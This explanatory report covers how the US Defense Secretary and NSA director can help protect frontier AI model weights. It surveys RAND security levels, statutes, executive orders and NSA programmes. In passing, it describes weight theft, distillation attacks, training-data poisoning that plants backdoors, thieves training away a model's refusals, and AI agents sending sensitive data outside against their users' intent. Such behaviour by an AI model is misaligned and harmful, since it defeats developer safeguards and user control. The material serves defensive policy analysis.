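# The Defense Secretary, the NSA director and the protection of American frontier AI models

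## What is being protected, and which officials are responsible?

Since 2024, US law and presidential directives have given the Defense Secretary and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) specific duties over the most capable AI models. The Secretary is the civilian head of the Defense Department, and the NSA is the department's agency for intercepting foreign communications and securing classified computer systems. Those duties are to help companies guard models from foreign theft, judge which models are dangerous enough for the government to examine early, and secure the AI that the armed forces buy. Private companies develop and own these models, so much of the work concerns property that the government does not control.

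### Frontier models and their weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. According to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, guidance for the US intelligence agencies defines it in much the same way, as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge on widely accepted public benchmarks. A model loses the label when better ones overtake it.

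The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever copies them has the model. Training a frontier model takes huge amounts of computing power and data. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND whose vocabulary the field still uses, cited reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense but needs chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which the weights themselves may reveal. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that such models read and write.

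Theft also removes the developer's safeguards. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and can monitor how customers use them, but Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security* that a thief can train the refusals away and use the model unmonitored. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works out how AI companies could withstand attack by a leading state.

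### Theft, distillation and sabotage

A foreign state can benefit from an American model or harm it in three main ways: stealing its weights, using its answers to copy its abilities, or corrupting it during training.

RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model, in nine categories. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting software that nobody has updated or tricking an employee out of a password. Others need no hacking. An intelligence service can bribe or blackmail staff, send its own agent to apply for a job, or read the faint electromagnetic signals that leak from equipment. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38 methods against real targets, although not necessarily against AI companies.

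A distillation attack copies much of a model's ability without taking its weights. The attacker sends the model a very large number of questions, records the answers and trains another model on them. Locked data centers do little against this, because an ordinary customer account gives the attacker all the access they need. The company has to catch the attacker among its customers, and RAND's countermeasures include limits on how many queries one set of credentials may make. These limits depend on reliable identity checks. Cynthia Kaiser, a former official in the FBI's cyber division, said in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* that hackers already buy American identities on the black market to reach restricted models. RAND's experts agreed in 2024 that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was very uncertain, so it was unclear how much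 ability an attacker could extract this way.

Sabotage damages the model instead of copying it. An attacker might slip material into the training data so that the finished model performs badly or carries a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input sets off. Developers gather much of their data from public sources, which makes it hard to police. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, want companies to hold all outside data in an isolated staging area until automated checks and human reviewers have cleared it. They concede that reliably detecting poisoned data is an unsolved research problem. In a 2025 talk, Thiergart gave a reason to expect sabotage even from a rival that has caught up and has nothing left to steal. Once AI systems do much of the research that produces the next AI systems, a delay of weeks could make the leader lose its place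 for good. That is a forecast, and Thiergart offered no documented case.

The techniques and know-how behind the models are also worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, examines how they could be stolen. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a stolen technique can be worth years of work. A technique is also harder to guard than a file of weights, because it may amount to a few lines of code and exists in documents, chat messages and researchers' heads. The experts consulted for the study rated theft through people, including through loose talk at conferences and social events, as highly feasible even for weak attackers.

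### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 people for the 2024 report, including government security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies. It sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level (SL) for each class. In the table below, the measures for the first four levels come from RAND's summary, and those for SL5 come from the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues.

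| Level | What it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through copy-resistant software, an insider-threat program |
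| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on the rate of output |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection, facilities built to the rules for secret intelligence work |

SL4 and SL5 differ in how high a priority a state gives to stealing the model. The most capable cyber powers can run more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year, but they rarely mount top-priority operations, in which a team tailors its methods to a single target. Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, expertise years ahead of anything public, up to $1 billion and several years to spend.

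Against such an attacker they propose a network with no connection to the outside world. Within it, every machine that touches the weights would sit in a still more isolated "Weight Enclave." The line out of each enclave would physically limit how fast data can leave. Frontier weights run to terabytes, and two terabytes would take more than three weeks to leave at one megabyte a second. Staff would need intensive vetting before entering the most sensitive areas unescorted, and no one would work there alone. Visitors and employees would pass through mantraps, and shielding would keep electronic signals from leaking out of the building.

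This has drawbacks besides its financial cost. Training one model across several sites might become infeasible, because large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart has also argued that US security clearances take too long for the AI industry, which employs many foreign nationals, and that strictly limiting what each person knows, as secret programs usually do, would slow research prohibitively. Some of the hardware does not exist yet. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, rely on a separate processor to keep their memory private, and Nvidia's security model does not cover physical attacks.

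SecurityWeek reported in 2024 that RAND thought the necessary measures could take five years to deploy. The task force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to move to SL5 within six months of deciding to. OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, contributed to the draft. The draft is still preliminary, and RAND's levels were never a compliance standard. RAND's experts also disagreed much more about what the strongest attackers can do than about the weaker ones, so the top of the scale is its least certain part.

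Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were completing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with a few starting on SL4 and some well below. This was one informed person's impression, since the companies do not publish their security levels. In an undated essay for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, several people who wrote the RAND report said that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top-priority state operation. They also found the companies' public commitments weak. Google DeepMind, for example, planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Those commitments may have changed since.

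More recent evidence points the same way, though it doesn't measure the gap. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 14 leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked what AI security most needs. They ranked a government policy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first, and better sharing of intelligence and incident reports second. The group was small, and some of the paper's writers disclose that they work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers. Still, the top priority, deterring foreign states, is beyond any company.

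The IFP essay also gives an economic reason to expect companies to underinvest in security. If a foreign service plants a backdoor for use in a future war, the developer's profits do not suffer in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security while its rivals do not will fall behind them. Neither argument shows that SL5 is worth its cost today, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that judgment to others. They do say that companies may be unable to reach the top two levels without help from the national security agencies.

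### Protecting, assessing and using

The law and the directives give defense officials three jobs, one of which is helping companies protect their models. News reports often treat the three jobs as one.

When the government protects a model, it treats the model as a valuable asset, a foreign state as the threat, and the company as the potential victim. The NSA can advise the company, mainly through its AI Security Center.

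When the government *assesses* a model, it treats the model as the possible danger and asks what a hacker could do with it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos made this question urgent in 2026 because it could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that Anthropic held back the public release and gave 150 key players in cyber defense a preview so that they could start on repairs. President Trump signed that order, Executive Order 14409, on June 2, 2026. It directs the NSA to test the hacking ability of new models through a classified process.

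The Defense Department is a customer when *securing the military's own use* of AI, and it has to know that a model on its networks works as promised and that nobody has tampered with it. The June order also tells the Defense Secretary to prioritize the cyber defense of the department's own systems. The most sensitive are national security systems, which federal law (44 U.S.C. 3552) defines as government systems used for intelligence, military command or weapons, among other things.

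Protecting a model from theft, preventing its misuse and making it reliable enough for military use are separate jobs. A company could keep its model weights perfectly secure and still sell a dangerous hacking tool to any paying customer. A model that poses no danger to the public could still be too unreliable for a command post.

### The chain of command

The NSA is part of the Defense Department, and its director answers to the Defense Secretary. It is also one of the intelligence agencies that the Director of National Intelligence coordinates, which is why IANS's *NSA nominee urges speed, integration in US cyber defence* describes it as working under that official's authority. The Defense Secretary's authority over the NSA is stronger. Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to head the intelligence community and oversee its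 shared program. But the post's influence has always depended more on the president's confidence than on the statute, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Acting DNI and the Intelligence Office Trump Wants*. The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton to the post on July 28, 2026, by 51 votes to 47. Clayton told senators that the office should stay lean and keep out of operations, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Confirms Jay Clayton as Director of National Intelligence*.

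The NSA's two missions are foreign signals intelligence, which means intercepting other countries' communications, and cybersecurity, above all for national security systems. The director holds a separate title, National Manager, as the official responsible for the security of those systems across the government. Both missions bear on AI companies. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so an agency that listens to foreign spies may learn of an operation before its target does. The cybersecurity mission supplies methods, such as an NSA rule for links between sites that Thiergart and colleagues borrow. It calls for two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

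The NSA director also leads US Cyber Command, the military organization that attacks and defends computer networks. General Joshua Rudd, then the nominee for both posts, defended the arrangement to the Senate in January 2026. Spying and disruption take place on the same foreign networks, and Rudd argued that under separate leaders, intelligence priorities and military operations would diverge and decisions would slow. He also accepted that the arrangement should be reviewed as Cyber Command matures.

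The Senate confirmed Rudd as NSA director on March 10, 2026, by 71 votes to 29 (Reuters, *US Senate confirms National Security Agency director, ending long vacancy*). President Trump had fired the previous director, General Timothy Haugh, and Haugh's deputy in April 2025 without giving a reason. In June 2026, IBTimes UK named Rudd as head of both the NSA and U.S. Cyber Command. In September, the NSA was planning five new mission centers, including one for AI, with work to begin in October (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*).

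Pete Hegseth is the Defense Secretary as of December 1, 2026 (Myers, 2026, *Is the Defense Department really cutting 20% of its generals?*). Presidential orders have used the titles "Secretary of War" and "Department of War" since September 2025, and the department uses them too (War Department, August 2026, *Hegseth*). Statutes keep the older names, so an act of Congress that assigns a duty to the Secretary of Defense and an executive order that assigns one to the Secretary of War apply to the same person.

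## What does the law allow the Defense Secretary and the NSA director to do for, or to, an AI company?

The Defense Secretary commands the NSA, but no peacetime statute puts the Secretary or the NSA director in charge of a private AI company's network. They can share intelligence with a company, test its defenses and help vet its staff if it agrees. Otherwise, they need a statute, a court order or a contract the company has already signed.

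### Statutes, orders, memoranda and contracts

Statutes rank highest after the Constitution. Congress can use them to impose duties on private companies and give officials power over them. Executive orders and presidential memoranda are instructions from the president to the executive branch, and government lawyers treat the two as equal in legal force. The practical difference is that executive orders normally appear in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, while a president can keep all or part of a memorandum secret. Any president can cancel a predecessor's orders and memoranda. President Trump did so on June 5, 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security. A contract ranks lowest because it binds only the parties and cannot override a statute. It may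 still matter most to a company that sells to the military, because the company has promised to do things that no order could have made it do.

A president can order an official to use a power over companies that Congress has already granted, but cannot create a new one. The Supreme Court set this limit, the main one on presidential orders, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* in 1952. President Truman had ordered the Commerce Secretary to seize the country's steel mills and keep them running during the Korean War. The Court ruled against him, six to three, because neither an act of Congress nor the Constitution gave him that power.

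Executive Order 14409 stays well inside that limit. It gives orders to officials and invites developers to join a voluntary framework, through which they can give the government access to a powerful model up to 30 days before other outside partners receive it. The order states that nothing in the section on this framework authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. That statement applies only to that section, and a later clause preserves whatever authority other laws give to agencies. If a statute allowed the government to hold a model back, the order would not prevent it from doing so.

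The order and NSPM-11 end with the same three general provisions, which appear in most such documents. One preserves every agency's legal authority. Another makes the documents subject to existing law and available funding, so an official cannot use them to justify breaking a statute or spending money Congress has not provided. The last gives no one a right to enforce them in court. If the NSA kept an unreleased model for 60 days instead of 30, or let details of it leak, the developer could not sue for breach of the order. It would have to show that the agency had broken a statute, or rely on confidentiality terms it had negotiated beforehand.

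NSPM-11 also relies on companies' consent to protect their models, and they can decline all the help it offers. It tells the Defense Secretary, the Energy Secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA director to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced American AI. The help includes threat intelligence, joint exercises in which friendly attackers probe a system, and better physical security for data centers.

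The memorandum requires agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, even where the company is only a subcontractor. One of those policies is that no company should be able, without the government's approval, to disable or materially alter an AI system that the military depends on. An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year but must report it to the White House. Ending a contract takes business away from a company but doesn't give the government control of its model. The government can go further with supply-chain risk designations and the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require a company to fill government orders before those of other customers.

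### The Secretary's authority over the NSA

Two statutes put the NSA under the Secretary's direction. Section 113 of Title 10 gives the Secretary, subject to the president, "authority, direction, and control" over the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Section 3038 of Title 50 requires the Secretary to ensure, through the NSA, that the country has a unified organization for signals intelligence and that its findings reach authorized recipients promptly, unless the president or the National Security Council directs otherwise. The Secretary must also respect the powers of the Director of National Intelligence. These provisions govern the department and give the Secretary no authority over the companies its analysts talk to. The same is true of a U.S. Code provision that requires the Secretary to run a program defending the department's critical information and networks.

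Congress has also added AI security to the NSA director's duties. A December 2024 law, which appears as a note in Title 50, gave the director 90 days to set up the AI Security Center. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), section 6601 of the FY2026 act directs the NSA director to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states. As the Service summarizes it, the section does not require companies to follow the guidance.

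### The National Manager's reach

The NSA director's power to give orders to other agencies comes from the role of National Manager, and it covers only national security systems. A 1984 White House directive established a national manager. It also told officials to encourage, advise and sometimes assist the owners of private systems when securing those systems would serve the national interest, but it did not provide for orders to the owners. Congress was uneasy about an intelligence agency setting rules for ordinary computers, so in the Computer Security Act of 1987 it gave the job of writing standards for unclassified civilian government systems to the body now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The White House's *National Security Directive 42* (1990) set the National Manager's role for the next 36 years, and in 2022 President Biden's memorandum NSM-8 added the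 power to issue binding directives to agencies.

On June 12, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) rescinded the 1990 and 2022 documents and restated the role. Many descriptions of the role still cite the rescinded documents.

The National Manager can now issue an emergency directive when a known or reasonably suspected threat puts national security systems in substantial danger, or when intelligence shows that an adversary has the ability and intent to target them. The directive goes to an agency head through a senior technology official and can require any lawful action to protect the system. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, such action can include immediate operational changes at any federal agency.

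The Committee on National Security Systems now issues the permanent rules. Its members are the Defense Secretary, the Director of National Intelligence, the NSA director and the head of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), all of whom act through deputies or technology chiefs. A member of the National Security Council staff chairs the committee. NSPM-12 gave the committee 90 days to decide which of the National Manager's existing standing directives to keep as its own, after which the National Manager was to withdraw them. The NSA director therefore kept the emergency power but needs the committee to make permanent rules. The NSA also supplies the committee's permanent staff and technical advice, so it probably has more influence than one seat in four suggests.

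Part of the National Manager's role rests on a statute. A 2022 law, in a note to Title 44 of the U.S. Code, provides for the official to set minimum cybersecurity requirements for the intelligence agencies' national security systems and to update them at least every two years. The head of an intelligence agency can exempt a system, and Congress receives an annual report on the exemptions. Most of the rest of the role depends on presidential directives, which another president could rewrite.

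These powers do not extend to a company's own network. Title 44's definition of a national security system does include systems that a contractor or other organization operates on an agency's behalf. If an AI company runs a model for the Defense Department on a classified cloud, that cloud is a national security system, but the cluster where the company trains its next model is not, even if the same engineers maintain both. A thief who wants the newest weights would target the training cluster, where the National Manager cannot order anything.

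Even for the classified cloud, the emergency directive goes to the Defense Department, which must then use the contract to make the company act.

Title 44 divides the government's own systems among several officials, and NSPM-12 fills in the emergency powers over national security systems:

| System | Who oversees its security | Who can issue an emergency directive |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary systems at civilian agencies | OMB sets policy and the Homeland Security Secretary administers it | The Homeland Security Secretary |
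| Defense Department systems whose compromise would cripple its mission | The Defense Secretary | The NSA director, as National Manager |
| Intelligence agency systems of the same importance | The Director of National Intelligence | The NSA director, as National Manager |
| National security systems at civilian agencies | The head of the agency, with OMB checking compliance | The NSA director, as National Manager |
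| An AI company's own network | The company | Nobody |

The Homeland Security Secretary, whose department includes the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), can also search an agency's ordinary civilian systems for intruders without telling the agency. The National Manager must inform an agency's chief information officer before examining its national security systems. Neither power extends to a private network that does no government work.

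### Information about Americans, and the use of soldiers

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981 and later presidents amended, is the basic charter for US intelligence agencies. It authorizes the NSA to collect signals intelligence for foreign intelligence and counterintelligence purposes, and it restricts what the agencies may do with information about "United States persons." The term covers citizens and permanent residents. It also covers companies incorporated in the United States, unless a foreign government directs and controls them, so an American AI developer is a US person.

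Under Executive Order 12333, an intelligence agency may collect, keep or share information about a US person only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved, and only if the information falls into one of the order's categories. These include foreign intelligence, counterintelligence and information that the person has agreed to hand over. Inside the country, agencies must use the least intrusive method feasible. If the police would need a warrant to use a method, the Attorney General must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. For most electronic surveillance inside the country, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 also requires an order from a special court.

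The NSA can study a foreign spy service that is targeting an American AI lab, but it cannot target the lab merely because the lab has something worth stealing.

Only Congress can change the protections in the 1978 act, but a president can change those in Executive Order 12333 without Congress, and perhaps without announcing it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Senator Russ Feingold complained that the George W. Bush administration's warrantless wiretapping program broke both the act and the order, and that the administration apparently believed it had tacitly amended the order by acting against it. Feingold and Senator Sheldon Whitehouse proposed a ban on such secret changes, but it did not become law.

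The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force to enforce the law, unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. A related statute requires the Defense Secretary to keep service members from directly taking part in searches, seizures and arrests. The Secretary therefore could not send a Cyber Command team to search an AI company for evidence of espionage, or have soldiers arrest an employee who was selling model weights. The military can still lend the police equipment and give them information gathered in its normal work. The act does not name the NSA, which employs many civilians, so whether it applies to them is open to argument, but Executive Order 12333 binds them in any case.

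### The law that protects companies that share threat information

A company that has found an intruder may hesitate to tell anyone, because its report could end up in a lawsuit or look like collusion with a competitor. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or with each other, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Sharing is voluntary. The act has the same initials as the agency CISA, which has caused confusion in the Senate.

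ExecutiveGov's *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11* describes the law as protecting companies that share threat data with agencies such as the NSA and CISA. A company may report directly to the NSA, but it is generally protected from lawsuits only if it sends the report through the Department of Homeland Security's system, which passes it on to the other agencies. Congress allowed the president to set up a second channel elsewhere in the government, but barred the Defense Department and the NSA from running it. An AI company's lawyers would therefore probably want the first report to go to Homeland Security.

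The law also fits distillation attacks poorly. Its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only violates a consumer terms-of-service agreement, and a distiller working through ordinary customer accounts may, on paper, have done little else. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence. He told Roll Call that the existing definitions arguably cover much of what AI requires, but that Congress should add distillation attacks to them.

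The information-sharing law's original ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025. According to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), it lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown and again in early 2026, and each time Congress revived it for a few months. The current extension runs out on December 11, 2026. Representative Joe Courtney said on December 5 that negotiators would probably extend the government's temporary funding into March (Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*). Congress has been renewing the law in such funding bills, so another short extension is likely.

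Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, has blocked a long-term renewal and wants an amendment barring the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House put an extension to 2035 into its annual defense bill and that 35 business associations want the final version to keep it. The Senate failed in July to open debate on its own version. Paul's position will weaken in January, when Democrats take over the Senate's committees. They won both houses of Congress in November, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026).

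The uncertainty may have done less harm than industry groups suggest. Daniel, who wants the law renewed, had not seen much change in how companies share information, though the doubt may have discouraged other companies from starting to share. The greater risk may be to newer programs. In a letter that Federal News Network quotes, business groups said that Gold Eagle, the Treasury Department's new clearinghouse for software flaws, could fail without the law's protections.

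### If a foreign service is inside an AI company's network

Suppose the NSA intercepts a foreign intelligence service's communications abroad and learns that the service is inside an American AI company's network. The intruders are moving toward the servers that hold the company's model weights.

The NSA has done nothing unusual so far, since collecting intelligence on foreign spies abroad is its main job under Executive Order 12333. The company's name in the intercepts is information about a US person, but it is also counterintelligence, so the order allows the agency to keep it and share it under the approved procedures. The NSA can tell CISA and the FBI, which leads counterintelligence inside the country.

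Any of the three agencies may warn the company, though in practice the FBI or CISA often does so. NSPM-11 lists threat intelligence among the things the NSA may share with willing companies. Because the intercept is classified, the NSA must either find a company employee with a security clearance or remove whatever would reveal how it learned of the intrusion, which can slow the warning. It may also delay for fear that the intruders will notice and change their methods. The intelligence agencies' formal duty to warn covers threats to kill, seriously injure or kidnap people, but not the theft of files.

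Once a company knows that a foreign intelligence service has broken into its systems, it can monitor those systems, cut the intruders off and hire a security firm without anyone's permission. It cannot legally break into the foreign service's servers to retrieve or delete the stolen files, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes unauthorized access a crime and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 does not permit it.

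If the company consents, FBI or CISA staff could also work on its network, and NSA specialists could assist them. Executive Order 12333 allows intelligence agencies to lend experts to other departments if the lending agency's general counsel approves. The federal wiretap law allows government investigators to intercept an intruder's communications on a computer without a warrant if the computer's owner authorizes it and they do not collect anyone else's communications. Handing over what customers have typed into the company's chatbot raises a separate legal question, so a careful agreement would specify which machines and data it covers and when it ends.

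If the company refuses, the NSA cannot enter its network on its own authority. The FBI could ask a federal judge for a search warrant, or the Justice Department could go to the foreign intelligence court, which can approve surveillance on the network if there is probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using the network. The target would be the spies, so the company would not have to be suspected of anything, and the court could order it to help. In an emergency, the Attorney General can approve the surveillance first and apply to the court within seven days.

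A warrant can sometimes let the government alter private computers as well as monitor them. In 2021 a federal court in Texas allowed the FBI to delete hackers' access tools from hundreds of American computers running Microsoft's email server software, without first asking the owners. The FBI removed the tools but did not fix the underlying flaws or look for other malicious software. A warrant that broad would still not let the government run an AI company's network or move its model weights to a safer place.

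The military has more freedom outside the United States. If the president and the Defense Secretary determine that China, Russia, Iran or North Korea is conducting an active campaign of cyberattacks, a 2018 law authorizes Cyber Command to disrupt it in foreign networks. If the intruders worked for one of those countries, Cyber Command could then attack the servers they were using abroad, and it would not need the company's consent. The FBI could also ask the NSA for more intelligence, since Title 50 lets intelligence agencies collect information abroad about foreigners at a law enforcement agency's request.

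If the intruders reached the classified cloud that the company runs for the Defense Department, the NSA director could issue an emergency directive telling the department to disconnect it, and the company would have to cooperate as far as its contract required. The company would still be responsible for defending the training cluster next door.

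## How does the NSA help companies keep their models from being stolen?

The NSA helps mainly with advice. Its AI Security Center can publish guidance, share intelligence about foreign hackers and provide technical support, all of which companies are free to ignore. In December 2025 Congress ordered guidance on preventing theft by foreign states, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered partnerships with AI developers. Neither the guidance nor any partnership seems to have been made public by early December 2026. The agency's most substantial public contribution so far is the advisory on Chinese distillation attacks that it issued with CISA and the FBI in September.

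### The AI Security Center

The NSA set up its AI Security Center in September 2023 inside its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which already worked with defense contractors. According to Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems*, the new center's aims were to find and counter weaknesses in AI systems, build ties with companies, universities and national laboratories, and promote good security practice.

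At first the Center was an internal office that an NSA director could have closed. Section 6504 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for 2025, which became law in December 2024, established it in statute. Its functions include writing guidance on defending against "counter-artificial intelligence," meaning techniques for extracting information about how an AI system behaves or for learning to manipulate it. They also include promoting secure use of AI among defense contractors and the people who run national security systems. The NSA director may add other functions.

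Most of the Center's early work was for organizations that use AI, and few of those build frontier models. The NSA's releases up to December 2025 covered the security of AI systems in general, the data that feeds them, and AI in the equipment that runs factories and power plants. Guidance from April 2024 included a short passage advising organizations to store model weights in an isolated enclave and harden the interfaces used to access them. That advice is sensible, but a company would need far more to protect its weights from a leading state.

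The web page of NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center still gives the center's purpose as promoting secure AI in national security systems and the defense industrial base, the companies that supply the military. The center was renamed in the fall of 2026, after the White House told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," but the statutes keep the old name. The page defines AI security as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing," which is broad enough to include theft.

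### The guidance that Congress ordered

Section 6601 of the 2026 defense act, which became law on December 18, 2025, directed the Center's work toward the companies that build the models by giving it the new function of writing guidance to defend AI technologies from theft by "nation-state adversaries." AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the full text.

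The NSA director must first identify vulnerabilities in advanced AI, focusing on problems specific to protecting it from theft or sabotage by a nation-state. The exposure of weights in a chip's memory while a model is running would be a more useful subject than advice to install software updates, because few other industries have that problem.

The director must also identify the parts of the supply chain, or of a model's development and lifecycle, that would be most valuable to a foreign state. The statute covers parts that would speed up the adversary's own AI progress and parts that would let it compromise American systems. This could help companies decide what to protect first, since they cannot protect everything equally well. The NSA is well placed to identify these parts because it may know what foreign spies have been looking for.

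The advice then gives strategies to "identify, protect, detect, respond, and recover" from attacks by states. These verbs are the headings of a widely used voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, so companies could fit the advice into their existing security programs.

The director then has to publish the guidance, but may choose who receives it and may classify it. A secret document that reached only a few cleared employees at a few companies would probably satisfy the law. The director may work with companies and researchers "on a voluntary basis" and may give them computing resources for that work. The section sets no deadline and requires no report to Congress.

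An earlier bill would have required more of the NSA. Representative John Moolenaar, who chaired the House select committee on China, and colleagues from both parties introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act in June 2025. It would have required progress reports to Congress and an "AI Security Playbook" with much the same contents as Section 6601 requires. It also asked the NSA to consider which levels of security would need substantial government involvement. Section 6601 dropped the playbook's name, the reports and the question about government involvement, which companies can't answer by themselves.

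The NSA doesn't appear to have published the guidance. Three documents from 2026 come close to parts of it:

- In March, the agency released guidance on the AI supply chain, which CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* describes as covering training data, models, software, hardware and outside services. It overlaps with the second element of section 6601, but it treats the supply chain as a source of risk to organizations adopting AI.
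- The September advisory on distillation gives strategies against one form of theft.
- In October, the NSA (2026) joined CISA, CAISI (the Commerce Department's AI testing center) and others in issuing ten practices for "control incidents," in which an AI agent does something its user did not intend. Such an agent might move sensitive data to an outside system. That could expose a company's secrets, but the thief in this case is the company's own software.

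None of these covers every stage of a foreign state's theft of model weights. A classified version of the guidance may exist, and the law would not require the NSA to announce it.

### What the June memorandum offers

Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 gave four officials 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to develop partnerships with willing companies. The NSA director works through the AI Security Center, and the president's science adviser must be consulted. The Energy Secretary's inclusion makes sense because the Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, which have guarded secret computers and buildings for decades.

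The White House memorandum names distillation as one of the threats and lists six kinds of help that the partnerships "may include."

Threat intelligence, which tells a company who is trying to break in and how, is the help that only an intelligence agency can give.

The memorandum proposes joint red-team exercises, or simulated attacks, which commercial testers already offer. NSA staff could imitate a top foreign intelligence service more convincingly, but using their best techniques on a company's network would risk revealing those techniques.

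Personnel vetting addresses the risk of theft by insiders. A company can check a candidate's references and criminal record, but it can't tell whether a foreign intelligence service has recruited the person. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article written before the White House issued its AI Action Plan in July 2025, cites the former Google employee whom prosecutors charged in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets. The memorandum does not explain how the government would help with vetting. If the government's doubts about a candidate come from an intercepted communication, the company may have to act on a warning it can't examine, and the candidate may never learn of it.

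Joint research is for security problems that "the private sector cannot undertake alone." Hardware that encrypts model weights so that even someone holding the chip can't read them would be an obvious candidate. The memorandum also offers help with the physical and cyber security of data centers.

The sixth item is the kind of technical support that defense contractors receive. The Cybersecurity Collaboration Center gives contractors several free services. One checks the internet addresses that a company's computers try to reach and blocks those the NSA knows to be malicious. Another scans the company's systems from outside for openings that an attacker could use, and a third shares threat information. These services greatly help a small machine-parts supplier with no security staff, but a frontier developer would gain less because it already has a security team and buys similar products.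 None of them would detect a distiller who signs up as a customer.

The comparison may also add less than it seems to, because companies with Defense Department contracts can already use the contractor services, and most of the leading American developers sell to the department. The main beneficiaries would be developers that do not sell to it and other companies with no direct military business, such as data center operators.

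The memorandum's rule on ending contracts with companies that defy its policies also permits an exception for sharing threat intelligence, though this would require a temporary waiver. The government could then keep warning a company about Chinese hackers while refusing to buy from it. That is sensible, since a stolen model is equally dangerous whether or not its developer has good relations with the Pentagon.

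No partnership under section 4(c) seems to be publicly known. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026 that the agency was talking to several leading developers and wanted "access to all the models," according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. He did not name the developers. The talks also covered early government access to new models, which serves a different purpose from protecting them.

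In the one working relationship that has been reported in some detail, the company is helping the NSA. According to SC Media's *Anthropic deploys engineers to NSA to aid Mythos use*, Anthropic sent about six engineers to help the agency use the company's Mythos model. The engineers may well discuss security with NSA staff, but nobody has described the arrangement as a way of protecting Anthropic. Companies and the NSA both have reasons to keep quiet about protective work, so the lack of announcements is only weak evidence that none is happening.

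### Thirteen million exchanges with Claude

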